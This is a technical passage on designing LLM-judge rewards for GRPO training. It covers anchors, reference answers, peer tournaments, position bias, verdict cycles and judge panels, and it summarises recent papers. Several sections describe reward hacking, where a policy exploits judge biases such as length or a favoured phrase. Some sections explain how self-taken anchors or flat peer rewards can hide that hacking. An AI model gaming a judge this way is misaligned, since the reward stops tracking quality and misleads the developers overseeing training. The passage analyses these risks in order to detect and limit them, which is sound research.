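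A fair test should compare anchors with ratings that use the same number of judge calls. Comparing a response with eight anchors in both orders takes 16 calls, which a trainer could instead use to rate the response 16 times. With Yagubyan's figures, averaging 16 ratings instead of using one would raise the chance of reproducing the average pair's long-run order from 59% to about 81%, or from 66% to about 96%. One advantage of anchors is that each gives the judge a different comparison to make, whereas a judge at temperature zero may repeat the same mistaken rating 16 times.

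### Why more anchors do not remove a preference for length

Now suppose the judge always picks the longer text. Response A, the better one, has 350 words and B has 650, while the eight anchors have 100, 200, and so on up to 800 words. A wins three comparisons and B wins six. With 32 anchors in the same proportions, A wins 12 and B wins 24, so adding more anchors this way still leaves B ahead.

If the bias is weaker, averaging over more anchors can make its effect more reliable. Suppose the judge decides by length in half of the comparisons and by quality in the other half, and makes no other errors. A then has 4.5 expected wins out of eight, and B has 5.0. With 32 anchors, the expected wins are 18 and 20, and random variation is less likely to hide B's undeserved lead.

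Adding the favoured feature to the anchors does not help either. If a judge rewards a closing phrase and every anchor contains it, a response without the phrase is at a disadvantage against the anchors while a response with it is not, so GRPO still reinforces the phrase.

Fixed anchors limit how much reward a policy can gain by exploiting one such preference. If a judge always picks the longer text, a response longer than every anchor wins every comparison. Making it even longer earns no more reward, but by then the reward no longer depends on quality.

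### Choosing anchors that separate the responses

If the policy's responses beat an anchor with probability w, the judge gives two of them different verdicts against it with probability 2w(1 − w). This is 50% when the policy wins half its comparisons with the anchor, 18% when it wins 90% and 2% when it wins 99%. The most useful anchors are therefore about as good as the policy's responses.

In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested this with 22 language models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0. Each model served in turn as the single anchor for ranking the others. They measured how closely each ranking matched one based on comparing every pair of models, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

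With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, the match ranged from 0.957 with Gemma 3 27B as the anchor to 0.818 with o3, the strongest model. Weak models also made poor anchors. Agreement with human rankings depended even more on the anchor, ranging from 0.581 with Qwen3 32B to 0.324 with o3. Across the five judges tested, switching from the worst anchor to the best improved this agreement by 0.18 to 0.31, at least as much as switching from the worst judge to the best when all pairs were compared (0.18).

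The strongest model failed as an anchor because it beat all the others on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts could not help rank the others. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models if the two get different verdicts against the anchor. With o3 as the anchor, 45% of the comparisons were informative, compared with 61% with o3 Mini. The share can exceed 50%, the limit for plain wins and losses, because the verdicts also recorded whether a win was slight or clear. Adding more randomly chosen anchors improved the ranking, but by less than switching from the strongest anchor to an average one.

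This evidence concerns rankings of different models, and a training reward is harder to get right. Responses from a single policy are usually closer in quality than those from 22 models, so the anchors must be closer to them in quality too. Judges also sometimes prefer A to the anchor and the anchor to B, but B to A. Don-Yehiya and colleagues average out these contradictions over hundreds of prompts, whereas GRPO calculates advantages from the responses to one prompt.

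A small test can identify useful anchors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimated how informative each anchor was from only ten prompts, and with at least three models to compare, their estimates correlated above 0.86 with the full results. A builder can similarly sample responses from the starting policy, compare them with the candidate anchors, and drop most of the anchors that nearly always win or lose.

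Keeping a few stronger anchors makes sense because the policy should improve. Lin and Lensenmayer chose 20 anchors from nearly 200 models, with win rates spaced about five percentage points apart, from about 2% to 96%. That spread suits a test of translation models that differ widely in strength. A policy in training covers a much narrower range at any one time, so many of those anchors would be of little use for scoring it.

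### When the policy outgrows its anchors

A successful policy eventually beats most of its anchors. If its responses beat a single anchor 95% of the time, all eight responses win in 66% of groups, and those groups provide no training signal for GRPO.

More anchors make uniform groups rarer, but they also allow a single judging error to produce a large advantage. Suppose seven responses beat all eight anchors and the eighth response beats only seven because of one mistaken verdict. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which is tiny here, so the eighth response gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had lost to every anchor. A trainer can avoid this by leaving out the division or by skipping groups whose spread in scores is no larger than the judge's noise.

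Lin and Lensenmayer's results show how quickly a fixed scale can run out. They calculate scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model i a strength θ_i such that

P(i beats j) = exp(θ_i) / (exp(θ_i) + exp(θ_j))

and then convert the strength to a score from 0 to 10. They selected their anchors in mid-2025. Preview versions of Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, released later, both scored 9.99 on translation into Japanese, so the test can hardly tell them apart.

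The Bradley–Terry model does not solve this problem in training. If the anchors' strengths are fixed and every response is compared with every anchor, a response's fitted strength depends only on how many comparisons it wins. The model therefore ranks responses in the same order as win share, although the gaps between their scores differ.

Replacing old anchors restores the signal, but after a major change, old and new scores are not directly comparable. Lin and Lensenmayer therefore number the versions of their anchor set. Their scores don't depend on which other models are tested, but each is comparable only with scores from the same anchors, judge, instructions and scoring code. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give more weight to the signal and recommend updating anchors as the models under comparison improve.

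For GRPO, the two aims need not conflict. The algorithm only compares responses within a group, so a trainer can change the anchors between steps as long as every response in a group is scored against the same ones. The trainer loses only the continuity of the reward curve, and can restore it by scoring saved checkpoints at regular intervals against a second, frozen anchor set. If reward drops suddenly after the anchors change, scoring one checkpoint against both the old and new training anchors shows how much of the drop comes from the change.

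Using the policy's own latest responses as new anchors can hide reward hacking. If the policy has learned a phrase that the judge overrates, it will beat old anchors without the phrase almost every time, and the suspiciously high win share may prompt someone to investigate. Against new anchors that contain the phrase, the win share falls back towards one half and looks normal. The builder should therefore have people read new anchors before adding them, or take them from other models.

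### Using a single reference

Several projects use only one reference per prompt, which takes much less work. Some use it to set a pass mark, others to calibrate a score or give the judge information.

In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter companionship chatbot using a reference reply as the threshold for reward. For each emotional conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote replies of varying quality and rated them from 1 to 5, and the researchers used a reply rated 3 as the reference. The chatbot earned an empathy reward of 1 if a specially trained judge preferred its reply to the reference, and 0 otherwise. A separate reward encouraged a human-sounding style.

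The reference is useful here because the reward is pass or fail. A fixed pass mark, such as a rating of 4, would be too easy to reach on prompts that the judge marks generously, but a reference adjusts the pass mark for each prompt. The middle rating also fits the evidence on anchor choice. However, all replies that beat the reference get the same empathy reward, so the policy cannot learn which is best.

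Before training, Zhang, Sun and colleagues sampled several replies per prompt from the policy and discarded prompts where it already scored high with little variation. This removes references that are too weak for the policy at the start, but not those that become too weak as it improves.

Their judge was less accurate on replies unlike its training data. It chose correctly in both presentation orders on 93.3% of test pairs resembling that data, but on only 69.0% of pairs with replies from a different model, Kimi-K2. A policy's replies also change during training, and a fixed reference cannot prevent the judge from becoming less accurate on them.

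Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *QUEST*, used a reference to calibrate scores for agents that search the web and write research reports. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote one reference report per task. A four-billion-parameter judge read the policy's report alongside the reference and rated both from 0 to 10 on every criterion of a rubric. With J for the weighted total, the score was

score = J(policy's report) / (J(policy's report) + J(reference))

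A score of 0.5 means the two reports are equally good. Xie and colleagues then converted the score into five reward levels. Rearranging the formula shows what each level requires:

| Policy's total as a share of the reference's | Reward |
|---|---|
| 100% or more | 1 |
| 90% to 100% | 0.75 |
| 82% to 90% | 0.5 |
| 74% to 82% | 0.25 |
| Below 74% | 0 |

A check of the report's citations could then reduce the reward by up to a quarter. If the reference's total is the same for every report in a group, dividing by it does not change their ranking. The reference can still help by giving the judge something to compare with and by setting sensible cut-offs for each task. However, a report slightly better than the reference gets the same rubric reward as one far better, so the reference also limits what the policy can learn.

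Xie and colleagues chose this design after two others failed. In the first, the judge rated each report without a reference, and about half the scores were close to 1. They blame the missing reference, but the judge could also give only three ratings per criterion (0, 0.5 and 1), which may have caused some of the ties. In the second, the judge compared each report with one from a stronger model and declared a win, tie or loss. The policy lost almost every time, so the rewards fell towards zero. Comparison with too strong an anchor is therefore useless for training, as it is for ranking models.

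To test how much the choice of judge mattered, Xie and colleagues had both the original judge and GPT-OSS-20B rank the same three reports for each of 45 tasks. The rankings were identical for 28 tasks, differed in one pair for 12 and in two pairs for five. The average Kendall's tau was 0.674, which means the judges agreed on about 84% of pairs. Most disagreements involved reports with similar scores, and such close cases are common in a GRPO group. Without the same test on reference-free scores, it is unclear whether the reference made the judges agree more.

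In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), Shi, Liu and colleagues instead give the judge a reference answer to use when choosing between two other responses. Unlike subtracting an anchor's score, this can reduce the judge's errors directly, for example by supplying a fact the judge lacks.

They tested 11 open models as judges on five sets of human preferences, and GPT-4o wrote most of the references. The judges' average accuracy was 73.7% with their own reference-free instructions and 79.1% with a reference. Adding a reference also raised the judges' agreement with one another from 76.6% to 81.4% of verdicts.

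Adding a reference to the prompt was not enough by itself. Two earlier sets of instructions that included the same kind of reference reached only 74.0% and 74.8%. Shi and colleagues' instructions told the judge how to use the reference, for instance by checking facts against it. On LLMBar-Adversarial, a set of pairs designed to mislead judges, accuracy rose from 67.8% to 74.9%, so references may also reduce some systematic errors.

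They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B in two stages. Each model first learned to imitate reference answers written by DeepSeek-V3. It then judged pairs of its own responses using the references and trained on its choices through DPO. The second stage raised scores by an average of 20.2 points on AlpacaEval and 17.1 on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks that use language models as judges. Judging without references gave most of this improvement, and using them added 5.3 points on AlpacaEval and 3.6 on Arena-Hard.

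These gains may not carry over to every open-ended task. The judge is instructed to consider how closely a response matches the reference and to discourage material that goes beyond it. That is reasonable for a factual question, but for a short story it would create a new feature bias towards stories that resemble the reference, and a policy could raise its reward by writing less original ones.

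## Comparing the policy's responses with one another

GRPO samples several responses to each prompt, so the judge can compare them with one another without stored references. Because these responses improve along with the policy, the policy cannot surpass them as it can surpass fixed references.

### Tournament designs and their costs

In a round robin, the judge compares every response with every other one, and each response's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Eight responses form 28 pairs. Single elimination needs only seven comparisons, because each one eliminates a response, but it gives little information about the losers. Even with a perfect judge, random pairing gives the second-best of eight responses a 1 in 7 chance of meeting the best in the first round. If that happens, the second-best response finishes with no wins, just like the worst.

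Joint ranking takes a single call, in which the judge reads all eight responses and ranks them. Another design that takes little compute uses one of the sampled responses as a temporary reference. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter writing model this way, picking the reference at random from each group and comparing the other responses with it. A response that wins gets an advantage of +1 and any other gets −1, with no further normalization.

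Over many groups, this method favours the same responses as a round robin, but each advantage depends on a single opponent. If the reference is the best response in the group, a perfect judge gives even the second-best response −1. *Writing-Zero* reports steadier improvement with this method than with a conventional reward model, but the comparison changed both the judge and how advantages were computed, so it does not isolate the effect of the temporary reference.

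| Design | Calls for eight responses | If the judge sees both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Joint ranking | 1 | 2 |
| Single elimination | 7 | 14 |
| One sampled response as reference | 7 | 14 |
| Round robin | 28 | 56 |
| Eight fixed anchors | 64 | 128 |

A round robin separates responses that are far apart in quality much better than close ones. Suppose the judge flips each verdict with a probability of 20%. Counting ties as half, the best of eight responses then finishes above the worst about 99% of the time, but above the second-best only 65% of the time. A direct match between the top two would rank them correctly 80% of the time. The round robin does worse because both are equally likely to beat each of the other six, so those matches only add noise to the comparison. This does little harm, since responses of similar quality should get similar advantages anyway.

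### From ranks to advantages

In *ArenaRL*, Zhang and colleagues argue that pointwise scores become less useful as the policy improves. Its responses grow more alike, so their scores fall in a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 0.9 out of 1, while the judge's noise stays the same or grows. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of these scores, and when that is small, noise produces large advantages. For one example prompt, they scored the same responses repeatedly and found that the noise was about as large as the spread between responses. One prompt can only illustrate the problem, but a builder can measure the ratio of noise to spread on other tasks by rescoring stored responses.

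Their method has four steps:

1. The judge scores two responses side by side, in both orders.
2. A tournament turns the results into ranks, from 0 for the best response to N − 1 for the worst.
3. The reward for response i is r_i = 1 − rank_i/(N − 1).
4. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages as usual.

Ranking eight responses always gives advantages of ±1.53, ±1.09, ±0.65 and ±0.22. This guarantees a wide spread but still amplifies noise. If all eight responses were equally good, one would still get +1.53 and another −1.53 by chance. Ranking helps only if the comparisons are more accurate than the scores they replace.

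Zhang and colleagues compared five tournament formats by training an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with each to plan trips using map and search tools. The table gives the share of test comparisons in which each trained policy's plan beat one from a strong commercial model. In double elimination, a response is eliminated after two losses. In the Swiss system, responses with equal records meet in each round and none are eliminated. Seeded single elimination first compares every response with one that the policy wrote by always choosing its most probable next word. It then pairs the strongest responses with the weakest, so that good responses do not eliminate each other early.

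| Tournament | Comparisons for eight responses | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 0 | 16.4% |
| Against the most-probable-word response only | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 32.5% |
| Round robin | 28 | 32.9% |

Seeded elimination nearly matched the round robin while using half as many comparisons. The order of the other formats is less certain, because a win rate near 30% on the test's 250 requests has a margin of error of about ±6 points.

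With 16 responses per group, seeded elimination reached 41.8%, while GRPO with pointwise scores stayed at 16.4%. Better comparisons may not explain the whole gap, because the tournament judge was given each response's reasoning and tool calls, while the pointwise judge was given only the final answer. Qwen3-Max, the judge used in training, was also one of the two evaluation judges, so some of the gain could come from exploiting that judge. The evaluation judges' verdicts matched people's 73.9% of the time, which makes it unlikely that exploitation explains all of the gain.

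### Repeating a tournament

Running several tournaments on the same responses also makes the scores depend less on the draw. In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang and colleagues shuffle the eight responses before each round and divide them into groups. The judge picks the winners of each group, which each get a point and advance. After all the tournaments, the code adds up each response's points and rescales the totals to run from 0 to 1.

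Qwen2.5-7B was trained to search the web and write research reports, with Qwen2.5-72B as judge. The table shows scores on Deep Research Bench, a set of open-ended research tasks, after two passes through the training data. In one format, the judge picks the better of two responses until one remains. In the other, it picks the best two of four until two remain.

| Tournaments per prompt | Pairs: calls | Pairs: score | Groups of four: calls | Groups of four: score |
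|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 50.2 | 3 | 53.1 |
| 2 | 14 | 53.0 | 6 | 53.6 |
| 3 | 21 | 47.8 | 9 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 28 | 55.0 | 12 | 50.3 |
| 8 | 56 | 53.8 | 24 | 55.1 |

A round robin scored 50.6, and the best pointwise method, which normalizes each rubric criterion separately, scored 50.7. Ordinary GRPO with one overall rating scored 32.1. The 4.52-point gain that Yang and colleagues report over the strongest baseline is actually the gain over the round robin. The gain over the best pointwise method is 4.38 points.

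That gain also comes from the best of ten settings, each with a single training run. Scores did not rise steadily with the number of tournaments, and three tournaments did worse than one in both formats. The ten settings averaged 51.8, only about one point above the baselines.

The training judge also produced these scores, so Yang and colleagues had a second judge, Qwen3-30B, evaluate the paired-format policies from the middle of training. The policies with one to four tournaments scored between 38.6 and 43.1, compared with 35.5 for the round robin. This supports the claim that the gain does not depend on one judge, although both judges are Qwen models. But of the four tournament settings, the one with three tournaments ranked first under the training judge and third under the second judge, so these results are a poor guide to how many tournaments to run.

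A better-replicated test with images found no such advantage. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, trained an image generator with GRPO and a single judge, changing only how the judge compared eight images. They trained each version 16 times and measured how often a separate model of human preferences scored the trained generator's image above the original generator's. Three repeated tournaments reached 60.4% and a round robin reached 62.6%, a difference well within the spread between runs. A round robin that used both orders for each pair reached 66.4%, clearly better than the tournaments.

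Tournaments also slow training more than their call counts suggest. In Yang and colleagues' tests, a single-elimination tournament took seven calls per prompt and pointwise scoring took eight, but training took about 60 hours with the tournament and 11 with pointwise scores. The tournament was probably slower because the judge has to read two long reports in each call and each round has to wait for the previous one.

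### Estimating strength from incomplete comparisons

If each response meets only some of its peers, its win share depends on which ones. A response that meets one peer and wins has a win share of 1, whether that peer is the weakest or the strongest. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Arena*, correct for this with the Bradley–Terry model, which Lin and Lensenmayer used to score translations. The model assigns each response a strength, and the difference between two strengths determines each response's chance of winning. Equally strong responses each have a 50% chance, a lead of one unit gives the stronger response a 73% chance, and a lead of two units gives it 88%. A program searches for the strengths that best fit the verdicts, so a win over a strong peer counts for more than a win over a weak one. A penalty on large strengths keeps an unbeaten response's strength finite.

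Responses finish at different times during training, so Zhou, Yang and colleagues compare each new one with the best, median and worst of those already finished. The second response can be compared with only one other, the third with two, and the remaining five with three each. Eight responses therefore require at most 18 comparisons, instead of the 28 required to compare every pair.

They tested this on mathematics and used the judge only when an answer checker gave all eight solutions the same result. Across six tests of mathematics, science and programming, the average score was 46.3 with the checker alone and 51.3 when the judge gave pointwise scores in those cases. It was 53.5 with a round robin and 53.9 with the reduced set of opponents, which used a third fewer calls with no visible loss in score. Solutions to a mathematics problem may be easier to place on a single scale than short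 stories, which can be good in different ways.

### What a more stable reward proves

Comparing all the responses at once can make rewards more repeatable. Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, took eight responses to each of 500 visual reasoning problems and computed the rewards four times. The variance of a response's reward averaged 0.026 when the judge scored each response separately and 0.016 when it ranked the correct ones together. To turn the ranking into rewards, they calculated each response's win share, counting each lower-ranked response as a win and each tie as half a win, and subtracted the average.

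This 38% reduction does not show that the rankings were more accurate, since a judge that always ranked responses by length would have zero variance. It also does not show that GRPO received a less noisy signal, because multiplying every pointwise score by 0.78 would reduce the variance by about the same amount without changing any advantage. A fair test has to compare the noise with the spread between responses. Including wrong answers also lowers the average variance of the ranking reward, because their reward is fixed at zero.

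Training results provide some separate support. The policy trained on joint rankings gave correct answers with consistent reasoning 54.7% of the time, compared with 52.3% for the one trained on pointwise scores. The problems had checkable answers, and the judge ranked only responses that passed the check.

In Chang and colleagues' image experiments, joint ranking had no such benefit, with a win rate of 55.0% against 56.2% for pointwise scores. Their judge's rankings also depended heavily on the order of the images. Shuffling eight images changed the top-ranked one in 62.5% of groups and changed the sign of at least one advantage in 89%.

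### When verdicts form a cycle

Pairwise verdicts can contradict one another, as when the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Each response wins one of its two comparisons, so all three have a win share of one half and GRPO gives them all zero advantage. If a fourth response, D, loses to all three, training makes D less likely but still does not distinguish between A, B, and C.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, found such cycles in 5% to 9% of groups of four responses, depending on the judge. Larger groups contain more sets of three and so have more chances to form a cycle. The paper attributes cycles mainly to random errors and repairs them in four steps:

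1. Draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of every comparison.
2. Put the responses in order. Responses that lose to nobody go to the front and those that beat nobody go to the back. When neither kind remains, the response with the most wins minus losses goes next.
3. Delete every verdict that contradicts this order.
4. Use the remaining wins minus losses as the reward.

If only A, B and C are present, the verdicts don't show which one is wrong. The procedure has to break the tie arbitrarily, and it may give A a reward of +1, B 0 and C −1. It works better in larger groups, where other comparisons can show which verdict is inconsistent with the rest.

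The measured benefit is small. On Arena-Hard, a 14-billion-parameter policy averaged 52.9 over five runs with the repair and 51.6 with plain win shares, a difference about as large as the spread between runs. Breaking the cycles by deleting random verdicts brought no gain, which suggests that the choice of verdict matters. For an eight-billion-parameter policy, the repair added 0.6 points on Arena-Hard and nothing on a writing test.

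The repair also misses many errors. If the judge reverses two responses that are next to each other in the true ranking and makes no other mistake, no cycle appears. Judges err most on close pairs like these. The repair also misses consistent biases. For example, a judge that always picks the longer response produces an order with no cycles.

For the same reasons, the cycle rate is a poor measure of a judge's quality. Liu, Zhang and colleagues tried several sets of instructions with one judge. The least accurate set (76.8%) produced the fewest cycles (2.3%), and the most accurate (85.7%) produced the most (6.7%). A cautious judge declares more ties, which cannot be part of a cycle.

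### Position bias inside a tournament

A round robin that shows each pair once can turn position bias into a bias for or against particular samples. In one version of the reward in Chang and colleagues' experiments, the judge always saw the earlier-sampled image first, and it chose the image shown first in 62.5% of comparisons. In a group of eight, the image sampled first was therefore shown first in all seven of its comparisons, and the image sampled last in none. Their average rewards were 0.625 and 0.376, although images sampled first were no better on average than images sampled last.

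This error adds noise to every group, though the generator cannot exploit it. Yang and colleagues' round robin also judged each pair once. If it presented the responses in a fixed order, the same noise may have put it at a disadvantage against their shuffled tournaments.

Using both orders raises a further choice, because the two verdicts may disagree. Chang and colleagues tested two ways of combining them:

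| How the judge compares a pair | Calls for eight images | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| One order | 28 | 62.6% |
| Both orders, with a tie if the verdicts disagree | 56 | 63.2% |
| Both orders, with the judge's confidence included | 56 | 66.4% |

The last method adds the log-odds of the two verdicts, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the judge's probability that a given image is better. Suppose a judge gives image A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and 40% when it comes second. The two verdicts disagree, so simple voting gives a tie. The log-odds are 2.20 and −0.41, and their sum of 1.79 favours A. A constant preference for the first image cancels in this sum.

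The best two-order method thus gains 3.8 points over a single order, or 3.4 points with additional runs (95% interval from 0.5 to 6.4). The second order alone accounts for only 0.6 of the 3.8 points, so most of the gain depends on having the judge's probabilities, which some commercial models do not provide. Judges that reason before answering would also need a different method, because Chang and colleagues read the probabilities from the first word of the answer.

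*RewardVerse* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids pairwise rewards for video because swapping the order of the two videos can change the verdict. Its judge scores each video on its own. To keep the scores from bunching together, the method gives the judge a rubric and averages the ratings from 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. A judge that gives 60% to a rating of 4 and 40% to a rating of 5 produces a score of 4.4.

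With this calculation, the rubric raised the standard deviation of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's scores on 240 videos from 0.26 to 0.47. When the same judge wrote its rating as a number instead, two thirds of the pairs still tied. The more widely spread scores still differed from human ratings, so Tang and colleagues went on to train the judge. Since their approach can spread scores out, bunching alone is not a sufficient reason to switch to tournaments.

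### When the other candidates change the result

In joint ranking, a poor response can change the order of better ones. Chang and colleagues showed judges three good images and added a fourth that the same judge rated worse. They tried up to fifty different worse images per set, and the winner changed with the added image in 34% to 46% of sets, depending on the judge. To estimate how much of this was ordinary noise, they repeated the test with fifty near-identical copies of one worse image, and the winner changed in 9% to 18% of sets. The added image itself almost never won.

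The same thing happened within GRPO groups. Replacing one losing image with another changed the top choice among the other seven more often than replacing it with a near-identical copy did, by 17.6 percentage points. Averaging over eight presentation orders reduced the difference to 11.8 points, so order was only part of the cause. These judges evaluated images, but Chang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a third response reversed a judge's preference between two texts.

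Comparing responses two at a time prevents a third response from influencing the verdict, but how a response ranks by wins can still depend on the rest of the group. In the cycle of A, B and C, each has one win, so all three are tied. Now suppose a fourth response beats A but loses to B and C. B and C then have two wins each, while A still has one, so A's advantage becomes negative although no verdict about A, B and C has changed. If the new response loses to all three, they stay tied. To pick a single best image, Chang and colleagues first remove any image if another image beats both it and every image it beats. Their training reward leaves out this step and counts wins, with half a win for a tie.

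### A scale that moves with the policy

The average win share in a round robin is always one half, so the reward curve cannot show progress. The same is true of the rank-based reward in *ArenaRL*. Yang and colleagues note that their training reward cannot show when the policy has stopped improving, so they use it only to check that the reward calculation works, and they measure progress on a separate benchmark.

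The flat curve can also hide reward hacking, as can new anchors taken from the policy's own responses. If the judge overrates a phrase, responses that contain it beat those that don't, and training reinforces the phrase. Once every response contains it, the phrase no longer affects the ranking, but the reward doesn't discourage it either.

### Choosing between peers and fixed anchors

Comparing the policy's own responses with one another suits tasks for which good references are hard to collect, and long runs in which the policy improves a lot. These responses are also usually close to the policy's current quality, as useful anchors must be. For small groups, the best-supported method is a round robin that judges each pair in both orders and uses the judge's probabilities if they are available. Seeded elimination is a reasonable substitute when each comparison takes a lot of compute.

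Group size determines which method needs fewer comparisons. With eight responses, a round robin takes 28 comparisons, while comparing each response with eight fixed anchors takes 64. The two methods take the same number at 17 responses, and with 32 responses the round robin takes 496 and the anchors take 256. With anchors, the judge can also score each response as soon as it is finished, whereas a full round robin has to wait for the slowest one.

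Fixed anchors are better when a builder needs to compare training runs or follow progress from the reward itself. They also make shared faults visible. If all eight responses contain invented statistics, neither method produces a useful advantage, because GRPO removes whatever the whole group has in common. But the builder can see the problem in the group's low win share against sound anchors, while its average win share against peers stays at one half.

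Developers who train a policy by comparing peer responses can still track its progress by scoring saved checkpoints against a frozen set of anchors. It is still unknown whether peer responses train better policies than a well-chosen set of anchors, because *ArenaRL*, *Tournament-GRPO* and *Reasoning Arena* did not include a baseline with several fixed anchors.

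## Combining several judges

Adding more anchors or peer comparisons averages out a judge's random errors but not its preferences. Other judges may not share those preferences, so having a panel of several judges score the same response can reduce errors that remain after repeated calls to one judge.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, divide each judge's error into a part c that all the judges share and a part u of its own. If these parts are independent and u has the same variance for every judge, the average score of n judges has the error variance

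Var(average error) = Var(c) + Var(u)/n

If the error that all judges share and the independent error of each judge both have a variance of 1, a single judge has a total error variance of 2, the average of nine judges has 1.11, and adding more judges can't bring it below 1.

Afrin and Shihab review earlier work that found this limit with reward models. Averaging several reward models often reduced over-optimization, especially when the models differed before fine-tuning, but policies could still exploit errors that all the models shared.

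### Mean, median and majority vote

The mean works well when the judges' errors scatter evenly around the true score, but one extreme score can distort it. Suppose two judges each give a response 7, and the code records a 0 for the third because it could not parse that judge's output. The mean is 4.67 and the median is 7.

In GRPO, such a failure can reverse the training signal. Suppose all three judges rate four responses 6, 7, 7 and 8, but the code cannot read one judge's verdict on the best response and records it as 0. The mean scores become 6, 7, 7 and 5.33, so the best response gets an advantage of −1.41 instead of +1.41. The median scores remain 6, 7, 7 and 8. A builder can also prevent the error by treating an unreadable verdict as missing and calling the judge again.

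The median fails when most of the judges make the same mistake. Suppose a response deserves a 5, but two of the three judges add three points because it claims to be thorough. The scores are 8, 8 and 5, so the median is 8 and the mean is 7. The mean is closer to 5 because the correct score pulls it down.

If just one judge has this preference, the mean reduces its effect but does not remove it. If two responses both deserve a 7 and only one makes the claim, the mean gives that one an 8 and the other a 7. The bonus shrinks from three points to one, but the policy can still learn to make the claim when the responses are otherwise similar. The median removes the bonus in this case, giving both responses a 7.

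Judges rarely agree exactly, so one biased judge can shift the median. If three judges' unbiased scores are 6, 7 and 8, and the judge who gave the 6 adds three points, the scores become 9, 7 and 8 and the median rises from 7 to 8. A larger bonus from that judge would not raise the median any further.

A majority vote is the median of yes-or-no verdicts. If three judges each accept 80% of good responses and 30% of bad ones, and their errors are independent, the majority accepts 89.6% of good responses and 21.6% of bad ones. Youden's J rises from 0.5 to 0.68. A trainer can also reward each response with the share of judges that accept it. This distinguishes a 2–1 vote from a 3–0 vote, so it produces fewer ties.

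Ratings need a common scale before averaging, because a judge that uses the whole range from 1 to 10 influences the mean more than one that gives only 6, 7 or 8. Afrin and Shihab therefore calibrate each judge on responses held out from training and evaluation.

### How many votes a panel is worth

The usual measure of a panel's independence comes from survey statistics. If the errors of any two judges have an average correlation of ρ, then

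effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the errors of n judges have equal variance and pairwise correlation ρ > 0, averaging their scores reduces the error variance as much as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges would. This number approaches 1/ρ as n grows.

| Judges | Effective votes at ρ = 0 | At ρ = 0.2 | At ρ = 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
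| 9 | 9 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| No limit | No limit | 5.0 | 2.3 |

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports that nine frontier judges carry about two effective votes. The judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They answered 1,000 questions from each of three collections in which 100 people had labelled every item. In two collections, the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, it was to choose the more plausible of two explanations.

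Kohli counted a verdict as an error if it differed from the majority of the 100 people, then calculated the correlation between the errors of the judges in each of the 36 pairs. On MNLI, the main collection, the average correlation was 0.391, which gives 2.18 effective votes. The other two collections gave 2.35 and 2.48.

A further test on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses, gave 1.99. Setting the formula equal to two votes shows the correlation that this implies:

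2 = 9 / (1 + 8ρ), so ρ = (4.5 − 1)/8 ≈ 0.44

The measured correlation on RewardBench was also 0.44.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of MNLI questions, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Kohli estimated that nine judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94% if they had made their errors independently. On the other three tests, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. But a builder needs labelled examples to know which judge is best, so a panel is still useful as protection against picking a bad one.

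Choosing judges from different developers did not solve the problem, since the most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the average correlation on MNLI from 0.39 to 0.46. Ambiguous questions explain only part of the overlap, because the panel still had just 2.67 effective votes on questions where at least 80% of people agreed on the answer.

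These figures may not apply to a GRPO reward, because Kohli measured errors across different questions, but GRPO cancels any error that affects every response to a prompt equally. A builder should therefore subtract each judge's average error on a prompt before calculating the correlations.

Afrin and Shihab show that errors in the gold standard look like errors shared by the whole panel. Suppose nine judges have independent errors with a variance of 1, and the builder compares them with a gold judge whose errors have a variance of 0.5. Every measured error then includes the gold judge's error, so the apparent correlation between the judges' errors is 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. The formula gives 2.5 effective votes instead of the true nine. They propose using two gold standards with unrelated errors, such as human labels and a gold judge. The builder measures one judge's errors against the first and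 another's against the second. The covariance between the two sets then reflects only errors that the judges share.

### What disagreement reveals

When judges disagree about a response, at least one of them is wrong. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, by Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), tests how unreliable such disputed verdicts are. The researchers generated a long report on 25 topics, inserted errors into about 60% of its sourced claims, and extracted 624 pairs of a claim and its citation. For each pair, the judges decided whether the source was relevant and whether it supported the claim, which makes 1,248 decisions.

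Six judges gave verdicts, which a person then reviewed. The judges were unanimous on 870 decisions and split on the other 378, which the reviewer settled. On the disputed questions, individual judges matched the reviewer 38% to 85% of the time for relevance and 43% to 67% for factual support. A reward based on any one of these judges would therefore be noisy on such questions.

Some of the disagreement came from the rubric. The relevance criterion also included whether the source supported the claim, so judges disagreed about sources that were on topic but contradicted the claim. Rewriting a criterion like this is cheaper than adding judges.

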